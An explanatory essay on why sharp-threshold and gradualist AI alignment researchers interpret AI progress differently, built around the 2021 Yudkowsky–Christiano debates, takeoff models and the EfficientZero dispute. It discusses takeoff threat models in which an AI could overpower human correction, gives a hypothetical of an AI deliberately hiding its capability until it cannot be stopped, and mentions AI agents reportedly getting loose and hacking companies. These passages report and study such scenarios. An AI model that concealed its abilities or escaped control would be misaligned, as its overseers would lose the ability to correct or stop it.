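# Why sharp-threshold and gradualist alignment researchers read the same evidence differently

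## The dispute, the people in it and the words they use

AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when no one can check what it is doing. Most people who work on it expect AI to become able to do any intellectual work a human can do (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and then far surpass humans (superintelligence). The takeoff is the period from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Alignment researchers have argued for almost two decades about how the takeoff will go, because that determines how safety work can be done. If danger builds up through many stages, researchers can try a method, watch it fail on a system too weak to do much harm, and correct it. But if danger arrives at one narrow point, they have to rely on a method that has never been tested there, and it has to work the first time.

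Sharp-threshold and gradualist researchers interpret the same AI progress differently. On the evening of 14 September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the results from 2015 to 2020, which both knew well. These results included AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and GPT-3, the largest step in language models up to then. Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied any predictions for those years, had been much more wrong than right. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered a minute later that events had departed from the gradual picture even further than he had expected.

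### The two views

On the sharp-threshold view, AI becomes able to defeat human correction at a narrow point. A misaligned system that turned on people before that point would lose, and its makers would learn something, but after it the system would win. The "critical try" is the first time a system could overpower humanity if it tried, and nobody can repair a failure of alignment there. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's head in 2021, think that success with weaker systems gives little assurance about that moment, and they expect it to come abruptly. According to MIRI's index to the 2021 debates, Yudkowsky thinks that nobody yet knows how to build AGI or how far off it is, and that once somebody finds out, the result will probably surprise people and very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. His view rests in large part on a "core of generality", a compact ability that works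 across almost all domains at once, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) add that AI tends not to stay at the human level for long, citing Go programs that went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

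Gradualists start from the premise that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one, and that the slightly worse one will already transform the world. On this view, capability and impact grow through many intermediate stages, each of which gives usable warning and practice for the next. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, explains that people will then see what is happening before the situation becomes desperate. They will have time to test systems a little below human level and to involve governments, and they need not get every technical detail right in advance. The drawback is that nobody is in control, because the outcome depends on ordinary political and economic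 competition. In a fast takeoff, alignment theory has to be ready beforehand, but whoever has the first AGI could at least do everything right without lobbying anyone.

The gradualist view doesn't imply a good outcome. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he thought the risk from misalignment was almost independent of takeoff speed, and that speed mainly affected how much people had to prepare ahead of time. In his 2018 essay, he gave the whole process only a few years and warned that people could easily mishandle it.

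### From 2008 to the 2025 book

The argument became well known in 2008, when thousands of blog readers followed a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution like the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many people build on one another's inventions over decades or centuries and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky thought that human-like AI would become superintelligent in somewhere between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains, an idea that progress in machine learning has since made outdated. The case for gradual change did not depend on that idea, and Christiano's essay revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

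Christiano also proposed a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, it must double over eight years before it first doubles within two. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year.

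A slow takeoff by this definition can still be fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can replace human labour completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output is about 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300 in successive years, the totals are 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The first one-year doubling is from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, the total rises from 101 to 200, which is just short of double, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. So a world economy that grows by 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent and then doubles just about qualifies as a slow takeoff. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, it would not qualify.

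Yudkowsky said he was happy to argue that no such four-year doubling would come first. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until the world ended, partly because regulation is so slow to let new technology into the economy. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thinks the world could end before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars.

He set out these objections in a series of chatroom debates between 5 September and 27 November 2021, which remain the fullest record of the disagreement. In the first, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued about whether an AI strong enough for a "pivotal act", meaning an action that keeps any later AGI from destroying the world, must already be dangerous. Ngo then asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay. On 14 September Yudkowsky did so almost paragraph by paragraph, with growing exasperation, until Christiano joined that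 night. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI timelines at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the researcher Carl Shulman joined the following week. Soares and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also took part. The last debate, in November, was between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the logs that make up *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and MIRI mirrored them on its own blog and on three discussion forums. The last went up at the end of February 2022. In the closing thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, five of the participants offered to answer readers' questions, most likely on 2 March. The logs are deliberately raw and hard to read. In much of the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, each man tries to establish what the other's view rules out, and Yudkowsky told Christiano, "You think in a different language than I do." They did agree on a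 bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and Christiano replied the same month with a list of points of agreement and disagreement. The argument reached a general audience on 16 September 2025 with Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which rests much of its case on the claim that humanity has only one try. In 2026 Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien published an anniversary post under the same title, looking back on a year in which AI agents got loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies. A gradualist can read the same events as usable warnings.

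### Smooth in what?

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend in some measure, and people in this debate often don't say which measure they mean. At least four things can change smoothly or jump. The first is technique, meaning the ideas, chips, data and computing power that go into a system. The second is measured capability, such as a Go rating or a benchmark score. The third is the effect on the world, which Christiano's doubling test is meant to measure. The fourth is the ability to resist correction, meaning whether a system could, if it tried, stop people from retraining it or switching it off.

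Techniques, capabilities and effects on the world often change at different rates. By Yudkowsky's account, AlphaGo contained only a small amount of innovation over earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go, so a smooth change in technique produced a jump in capability. A capability can also jump without much effect on the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that designers can already produce a vaccine in a day, and that cutting that to an hour would hardly bring it to patients sooner, because trials and approval take up the rest of the time.

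The combination that matters most for safety is steady change in the first two, technique and capability, and a sudden break in the last. Astral Codex Ten gives a simple example. Suppose an AI wants to destroy humanity and its IQ, now 200, doubles every six months. It estimates that it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do this, which it will reach in a year. If it expects people to switch it off once they see how close it is, its best plan is to appear less capable than it is until then. Its techniques and real ability improve steadily, while the scores its developers record look, if anything, slightly disappointing. At the end of the year, they can no longer stop it. Someone could agree with gradualists that technique and capability improve smoothly and still expect this outcome. However, the example depends on the AI keeping up the deception for a whole year, and a gradualist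 will answer that earlier, less skilled systems should try the same thing and get caught.

Smooth progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

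### "Slow" does not mean late

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms. Newcomers tend to think "slow" means that AI is a long way off. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people should stop using the word for this reason, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" or "soft" and "hard" instead.

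Christiano had stressed that slower takeoff means faster progress. His graph has a slow curve and a fast curve that reach superintelligence at the same time, so the slow curve has to start climbing earlier, and AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He objected that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach isn't fixed, because it depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually put that date later. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, then climbs gradually and reaches the top afterwards.

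Each is right about his own graph. Christiano's shows what must happen before superintelligence if we hold its date fixed. Yudkowsky's shows what the two camps believed in 2021, when Christiano, as MIRI summarised him, expected steady scaling over the coming decades. A forecast of slow takeoff therefore doesn't imply a particular date, and Christiano's own dates have changed a lot. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), released in November, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

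### Where people stand

Opinions vary within both camps. Soon after the 2021 debates, Christiano told Astral Codex Ten that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reports hearing from him that he now gives a slow takeoff, by his own doubling test, only a 40 percent chance. If that second-hand figure is right, the best-known gradualist thinks a slow takeoff is somewhat less likely than not. That would not mean he had adopted the sharp-threshold view, because AI output that grew fivefold a year would fail the doubling test but could still pass through many stages.

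Cotra argued mostly on Christiano's side in 2021. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) sets out a wider range of views, measured by how fast physical technology progresses after AI has automated all scientific thinking. On the fast view, AI research accelerates itself until it produces godlike AI within months, which then needs only months, weeks or days to invent things that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop must also include factories and chips, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who dismiss the risk of extinction expect no takeoff at all, which would make Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views look close by comparison.

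Shah is towards the gradualist end. He has long expected failures to show up first in weaker systems, where developers can fix them. Ngo is there too, though more because he doubts Yudkowsky's abstractions than because he defends any growth curve. According to a reader's notes on the debates, Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Ngo expects AI to take over more and more tasks without yet being AGI, and to misbehave clearly enough along the way to persuade governments to act.

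Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's view, asked whether there will be a longish period of "pre-scary" AI that people can study and learn from before the "scary" kind arrives. This question best separates the two ends of the range. Ngo thought such a period was likely. Yudkowsky said he would be surprised, but he granted that no single principle rules out five years or so in which output rises dramatically and the world does not end. For that to happen, several smaller things would each have to go differently from how he expected.

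## How gradual technical change can end in a sudden outcome

Yudkowsky doesn't deny that AI improves by small steps. He wrote in 2021 that, however fast the takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. But he claims that small steps in what engineers put into a system need not produce small steps in what comes out. Christiano thinks they usually do, at least where a lot of money is at stake. The two spend much of a long chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) arguing about why.

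### From technology to cognition to impact

In Yudkowsky's account, technology (ideas, chips, training methods) gives a system its cognition, meaning what it can work out, and cognition gives it an impact on the world. Either step can be uneven. A system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have hardly any of the finished system's ability, rather than 95 percent of it, if the missing idea is the one that makes the others work together.

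Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's 2018 essay repeatedly suggests that a design with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact, and he asked for examples. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. He added that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human impact.

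The companies are not his best examples. Customers go to the best shop, so a near copy can fail even if it works almost as well. Amazon and Bitcoin also started small and took years to matter. A week later, in his conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said more generally that new inventions rarely have a big impact at first and turn into industries as they grow. In Cotra's summary of his view, the big ideas arrive while the product is still bad, and it becomes good only after a long period of scaling up and routine adjustment.

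Yudkowsky said that a self-driving car that can handle 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless economically. Suppose a journey contains 300 such situations and the car has to get every one right. At 99 percent it finishes about 5 journeys in 100 without help, and at 99.99 percent it finishes 97. An improvement of about one percentage point has made a useless car usable. But a gradualist can point out that at 99.9 percent the car finishes 74 journeys in 100, so anyone watching would notice the progress before the car became usable. Yudkowsky granted that the 99 percent cars would already be worth running in a new city where they were the only traffic, but he didn't think anyone would be allowed to build such a city.

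He meant these cases to show that nearly complete technology does not guarantee a nearly complete effect, and he is right about that logical point. He complained that people tend to treat any scenario he sketches as the one thing his whole view depends on. Christiano answered that he had no strong view about how much technology the earlier systems would share with the decisive one. His main claim is about what the earlier systems could do. The 95 percent argument therefore does not refute that claim, but it does mean that Christiano needs some other reason to think that systems nearly as capable as the decisive one will exist.

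A small change in ability can also change incentives abruptly, as it does for an AI that hides its strength until nobody can stop it. People face similar thresholds. Developers may keep quiet about a half-finished capability that would attract unwelcome attention before it achieved what they want. A board may commit $100 million to scaling up a system after one exciting result, even though a slightly worse earlier system had excited nobody.

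### The neutron example

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is the nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. A pile of uranium that starts with 1,000 neutrons has 1,000 × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations.

If two piles each start with 1,000 neutrons, and *k* is 0.999 in one and 1.001 in the other, they hold about 905 and 1,105 neutrons after 100 generations. After 1,000 generations, they hold about 370 and 2,700. After 10,000, the first pile has an expected 0.05 neutrons, so the reaction has almost certainly died out, while the second has about 22 million. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a little more uranium moves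 *k* smoothly from just below one to just above it, and the same process then runs away.

Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the two values of *k*. In his view, a mediocre self-improver's improvements each lead, on average, to slightly less than one further improvement, so progress dies out unless people keep pushing it. For a great self-improver, the average is slightly more than one. He accepted that the mediocre system would come first, but thought it might come only a month or even an hour earlier.

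The analogy between self-improving AI and a nuclear pile has limits, and Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out one of them in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, when he first used the analogy against Hanson. A pile repeats the same step, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Because each improvement has to be new, he did not expect self-improving AI to grow as evenly or predictably as the reaction in a pile. One can still ask what its average multiplication factor is over many improvements. But new improvements might also get harder to find, in which case the factor would drop below one again.

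*Why AI may not foom* (2013) makes a more serious objection, that the model reveals little about how long self-improvement would take. When *k* is just above one, the number of generations needed to double is about 0.69 divided by (*k* − 1). At 1.001 that is 693 generations. If one round of AI improvement takes a second, AI doubles its ability in 12 minutes, but if a round takes a month, doubling takes 58 years. Crossing the threshold only determines whether growth can sustain itself. Self-sustaining growth is slowest just after the crossing and speeds up smoothly as *k* rises. A sudden outcome therefore also requires either very short rounds or a *k* that keeps rising fast.

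Yudkowsky has reasons to expect AI progress to accelerate. An AI could copy itself, read its own code and experiment on the copies, none of which humans can do with their brains, and it could run some of its thoughts thousands of times faster. Nuclear physics provides a further argument by analogy. In the first reactor, the multiplication factor, *k*, was 1.0006, meaning each generation of neutrons was 0.06 percent larger than the last. Its radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, the reactor would have exploded if its builders had raised *k* another 0.65 percent. Below that threshold, the reaction has to wait for neutrons that emerge after a delay, but above it the immediate neutrons are enough, so the time between generations collapses. Someone on Yudkowsky's side could expect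 AI research to speed up in the same way once it no longer has to wait for people. However, nuclear physics can't establish that research works like this.

### Why a slower system should get there first

"Foom" is the debaters' slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly to superintelligence. Christiano's main reply is that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the world-ending system. If that system can foom in a day, he said, then years earlier a system could foom in a month, and it would have done so first.

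The same reasoning applies to the slower system, which must have had a still slower one before it. The reasoning can be repeated back to the point where AI improves AI about as fast as human researchers do. Before that point, people make most of the progress and the AI's contribution hardly matters, so AI should take over the work when the two speeds are roughly equal. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano log, Christiano asks why AI would instead take over the work when it needs ten seconds to double its capability and human researchers need a year.

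The following week, Yudkowsky and Christiano identified exactly where they disagreed. Both accepted that an AI that can foom in two years would come before one that can foom in two hours. Yudkowsky said they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years before, since otherwise the faster AI would overtake it. Christiano imagined plotting how long each AI would take to foom, and guessed that this time halves each year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years at that rate, so the slower AI would have finished long before the faster one arrived. For the faster AI to win, the time would have to halve about every eight weeks or drop suddenly.

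Yudkowsky expects a sudden drop in the time an AI system would need to "foom", or improve itself explosively. He argued that if this time halved every year, GPT-3 should be able to foom given about a billion times as long as systems built 30 years later would need, and he didn't believe it could. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would keep producing web pages forever. He also accepted that there is some minimum below which the question makes no sense, though he thought it easy to reach. Cotra suggested that both men expect the time to foom to fall from infinity to a finite number, which Yudkowsky expects to be small and Christiano expects to be large and then shrink. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

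His own forecast is still explosive. He expected AI at some point to double the speed of all AI research, then to double it again after perhaps a year, again within another six months, and again within another three. If each doubling of AI output takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | AI output (start = 1) | Months left |
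|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 2nd | 6 | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| 3rd | 3 | 21 | 8 | 3 |
| 4th | 1.5 | 22.5 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 5th | 0.75 | 23.25 | 32 | 0.75 |

If output doubles in the first year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite at the end of the second year. In practice, a shortage of chips or some physical limit would slow it down before then. There is clear warning, because output has doubled a year before the end and quadrupled six months before it. But after each doubling, the time left is only as long as that doubling took. A government that waits for an eightfold rise has three months to act, and most of the growth is still to come.

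Christiano described a case in which he himself would expect a hard takeoff. People might refuse, or be unable, to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day change their minds. The AI would have been improving all along, but its whole effect would arrive at once.

Yudkowsky didn't accept the terms of this argument. He doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested the falling amount of computation needed for a given task, which Yudkowsky thought would be nice to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. A period in which AI does all AI research sounded to him like something that would come after the end of the world, and so would never happen. But he told Christiano and Cotra that there might be "a very weird 2-year or 3-month period" in which half-genius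 systems exist. The two-year figure matches the total of Christiano's series. Cotra had already said that Yudkowsky might not expect the technology to advance much more abruptly than Christiano did, and that much of the dispute was about the impact of earlier systems.

### The argument from crowded fields

Christiano gives an economic reason why a nearly-as-good system always comes first. He argues that advanced AI will be worth so much that people will see it coming and invest heavily. His 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano quote, reasons that if somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth somebody's while to raise half as much, train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world", and enjoy six months of absurd profits. In 2021, he expected annual spending on AI research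 and development to grow from around $10 billion to something like trillions.

Heavy investment then uses up the easy gains, so it is easier to improve something on which nobody has spent much money. Yudkowsky had brought up AI systems that don't work at all until their makers learn one particular training trick. Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects, but not at the frontier, where the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. Many small improvements remain there, and the more of them there are, the more steadily their total grows.

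So large jumps become rare where the stakes are high. Christiano said they do happen in areas where few people work because the results aren't worth much. He explained AlphaGo this way, as the result of a big laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers. A newcomer that is improving faster than everyone else could still cause a jump at the frontier if it stayed unnoticed until it was far ahead. He thought it would probably appear earlier, with something slightly worse than the existing best.

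These steps show only that crowded fields advance smoothly. Christiano's conclusion about takeoff also requires the decisive system to come from the crowded field. When questioned, he said he thought it unlikely that a technique could help with general problem-solving without also helping with all the things people already do with machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff". He thought AGI technology should at least include using AI to automate AI research.

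### The reply from unshared knowledge

Yudkowsky attacked this last premise in a long comment he added the day after the first debate. He drew on the investor Peter Thiel's idea that people innovate only if they believe in "secrets", things that somebody could know but that most people don't yet. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's argument requires that there be no such secret about how to build AGI, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the key path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought someone could easily do that. Companies could be putting a trillion dollars into AI while the decisive system was a strange prototype in an area with too little investment for anyone else to be trying the same thing. He thought that inventions, including the Wright brothers' aircraft, very often come from such areas.

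Even if the reply is right, investment can still use up the easy gains wherever it goes, and the crowded centre of the field can still advance smoothly. Christiano and Yudkowsky also seem to agree about what a sudden rush of money would do. If spending on a path would otherwise have doubled every year, a tenfold leap would deliver more than three years of growth at once. Christiano said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the total ever spent on research rose tenfold in a single year, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They disagree about whether such a leap is likely on the path that matters.

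Yudkowsky also questioned whether investors act as early as the argument requires. In September 2021, shares connected with Evergrande, a troubled Chinese property company, were falling sharply, several weeks after he had first read about its problems. He asked Christiano and Cotra why wise investment should make the effects of AI early and smooth if even heavily traded financial markets react late and abruptly. Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5 percent between Friday and Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky said that he had meant the wider swings in shares connected with Evergrande. The example weakens the premise that investment arrives early enough, but it has less force against the claim that well-funded fields run out of easy gains, which can hold even if the money comes late.

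Yudkowsky conceded that AGI might be developed in something like a gold rush, with competing firms making many small innovations, and even, though he found this harder to imagine, in exactly that way. He named chipmaking as an industry that advances like this, though he noted that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had a lead over its rivals. If AI turns out the same way, unshared knowledge no longer gives him a reason to expect a jump. He said he would still expect "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors", which would then have to come from the feedback in self-improvement or from an AI whose incentives change once it can get away with more.

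## Why one result can move two people in opposite directions

Yudkowsky can accept years of steady progress in AI and still expect the end to come abruptly, so steady progress does little to change his mind. That is reasonable if steady progress was about as probable on his view as on Christiano's.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A person can update a belief in the hypothesis by writing it as odds, so that 20 percent becomes 1 to 4, and multiplying the odds by the ratio. A ratio above one strengthens the belief, a ratio below one weakens it, and a ratio of exactly one should leave it unchanged, however impressive the observation looks.

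### An invented example

Suppose that benchmark scores rise smoothly for several years. The numbers here are invented. A researcher who believes in a sharp threshold starts by giving the gradualist view a 20 percent chance. She thinks smooth scores are 95 percent likely if gradualism is true and still 80 percent likely if it is false, because she expects the sharp change to come late and give little sign in the scores. A gradualist starts at 80 percent. He agrees with the 95 percent figure but thinks smooth scores are only 30 percent likely if gradualism is false, because the scores would probably have jumped by now.

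| | Sharp-threshold believer | Gradualist |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in gradualism before | 20% | 80% |
| Probability of smooth scores if gradualism is true | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of smooth scores if gradualism is false | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 3.17 |
| Belief in gradualism after | 23% | 93% |

Both have seen the same scores and done the arithmetic correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 60 points to 70. They agree about what gradualism predicts but disagree about how likely smooth scores would be if it were false. If she accepted his estimate of 0.3, her confidence in gradualism would rise from 20 percent to 44. If she instead thought smooth scores were 99 percent likely without gradualism, her likelihood ratio would fall just below one, and she would drop to 19 percent while he rose to 93.

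In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano each tended to infer the other's predictions for him. Yudkowsky said that whenever he applied his model of Christiano's view, the software industry of 1980 to 2000 refuted it, because small teams kept beating big corporations in those years. Christiano replied that he understood this, had mostly given up explaining, and would rather make predictions. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky expected a new idea to overturn the leading AI projects at the end, Yudkowsky should also think an outsider had a fair chance of overturning Google's translation service. Yudkowsky doubted that this was where they disagreed. Both thought that machine translation could be very good by 2024 and still earn its makers little.

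### The argument over EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky sent Christiano a new result that, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) had presented EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from very little play. The benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps of four frames each, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 games, not the 100,000 frames Yudkowsky stated. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human with two hours' practice scores 1, EfficientZero's median score was 1.09, compared with 0.415 for the previous best program, SPR.

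EfficientZero extends MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and searches through possible moves. Yudkowsky thought this was the most AGI-like part of current research, and that DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. Ordinary MuZero had trained on 20 billion frames, and a version designed to reuse its data had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky at first took the improvement to be between tenfold and a hundredfold.

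Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted to know how much more play the older method would have needed to match EfficientZero. Nobody had measured it, and the first author told Yudkowsky by email that the runs would cost too much. In *EfficientZero*, the pseudonymous writer gwern (2021) made a guess from a graph. EfficientZero had reached about 190 percent of the human score, and the data-reusing version of MuZero had reached about 50 percent. If scores rise in proportion to play, MuZero would have needed 190/50, or 3.8 times as much. Learning curves usually flatten, so the true figure could be higher, as Christiano suspected. The same rule of thumb gives about 2.8 for SPR, which held the previous record.

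EfficientZero's 3.8-fold gain over MuZero was ordinary by the field's recent trend. Christiano guessed that the field had improved about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold in the one after. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, February 2021) had already examined the trend more carefully. It compared how many frames successive programs needed to reach a fixed level of play on Atari, and found that efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. Over the two years between MuZero and EfficientZero, that rate would give a gain of between 2.5 and 5 times.

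The benchmark scores are less clear-cut. Three successive landmark systems, SimPLe, SPR and EfficientZero, came out at 16-month intervals. The median score rose 2.9-fold from SimPLe to SPR and 2.6-fold from SPR to EfficientZero, which looks like a steady trend. The mean rose 1.6-fold and then 2.8-fold, which looks like an acceleration. A few games account for much of the acceleration. In Breakout the best score rose from 48 to 414, while in Alien it hardly changed. Christiano checked each game and counted eight where the gain was both large and well ahead of the earlier trend.

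Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked on 5 November why the argument had continued after the estimate came down to fourfold. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and that it did not challenge Christiano's view.

### When it is fair to blame an assumption

Before anyone had settled the size of the gain, Christiano had given a different answer, that few people had worked on this benchmark. This answer would have mattered more if the gain had been large. A general view about AI progress cannot predict anything about Atari 100k without a further claim, in this case that enough people were already competing on it to have used up the easy gains. Philosophers call such a claim an auxiliary assumption. If the prediction fails, one can give up the assumption and keep the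 theory. Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that people can protect almost any belief this way, and that doing so can be perfectly rational.

Blaming an assumption is fair if the person stated it before the result came in, or if others can check it without relying on the result. Christiano does fairly well on both counts. In September, he had already told Yudkowsky that jumps happen in areas that few people work on because the results aren't worth much. He had not said that Atari 100k was one of those areas, but separate evidence suggests it was. According to Dorner, researchers began to focus more on learning from very little data only in 2019, and two of that year's best results came essentially from retuning a program first tested in 2017. A small academic group held the record that EfficientZero broke.

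EfficientZero's design also suggests that easy gains were still available. Its most important addition was training the program to predict its next internal state, using the state it actually reached as the target. SPR had already done something similar, without MuZero's search. When Ye and colleagues removed this component from EfficientZero, the median score fell from 1.09 to 0.34, below SPR's. Christiano thought that simply combining SPR and MuZero would have beaten the record comfortably.

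Ngo objected to this defence because DeepMind believed that learning from less data, and measuring progress on games like Atari, were steps towards AGI. If progress is supposed to be smooth because people work directly on what leads to AGI, then DeepMind's neglect of the problem is evidence against Christiano's view. Christiano answered that learning an Atari game absurdly fast is one of the less interesting Atari problems, and that one can't infer much about the size of the effort from the fact that some people at DeepMind cared about it. He would have been surprised by big progress if DeepMind had tried seriously in 2020 and failed, because he would then have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of achieving it.

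At DeepMind, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) had added much the same kind of training to MuZero in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, but they tested it on newly generated game levels and robot-arm tasks. The researcher Beth Barnes heard from a friend at DeepMind that people there had tried the idea before they were focusing on data efficiency, and had dropped it when it didn't help.

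Later results are consistent with the field having had easy gains that somebody then took. In early 2024, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported a median score of 1.286 for the successor program, only 18 percent above the original's after more than two years. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports another modest gain on the same benchmark, over a program from 2023. In hindsight, EfficientZero stands out more than Christiano's sequence of fourfold, twofold and fourfold gains suggested, though the later results compare scores, not amounts of play.

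But the assumption also weakens some of Christiano's own evidence. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a jump on a benchmark of little economic value is not evidence against gradualism, then smooth progress on such benchmarks is not much evidence for it. He had earlier shown Christiano a graph of AI records that might seem to favour gradualism, but most of those records had no great commercial value either. Christiano replied that most things people work hard on improve gradually. That is a reasonable general claim, but smooth trends can still support his view strongly only in fields where he would have counted a jump against it.

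He expects AI that is close to transforming the economy to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021, and he thought learning to play Atari games from little data was at least a thousand times more neglected than that. A big application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he said he would be truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work.

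### The cost of expecting anything

Yudkowsky should have to meet the same standard. He told Christiano that he sees the future as mostly not very predictable, with rare exceptions. No single event can count much for or against a view like that. Probabilities have to add up to one, so any probability he gives to surprising results must come from ordinary ones, and most results are ordinary.

Christiano argued that, because he gave events like EfficientZero a probability of about 10 percent or somewhat more, Yudkowsky could gain from one only if he had given it a higher probability. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that Yudkowsky expects 20 percent of new results to be jumps. Against Christiano's 10 percent, one jump doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Each ordinary result shifts them towards Christiano by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so about six ordinary results cancel one jump.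 After fifty independent results, the evidence would typically favour Yudkowsky by about 9 to 1 if his figure is right, or Christiano by about 6 to 1 if Christiano's is right.

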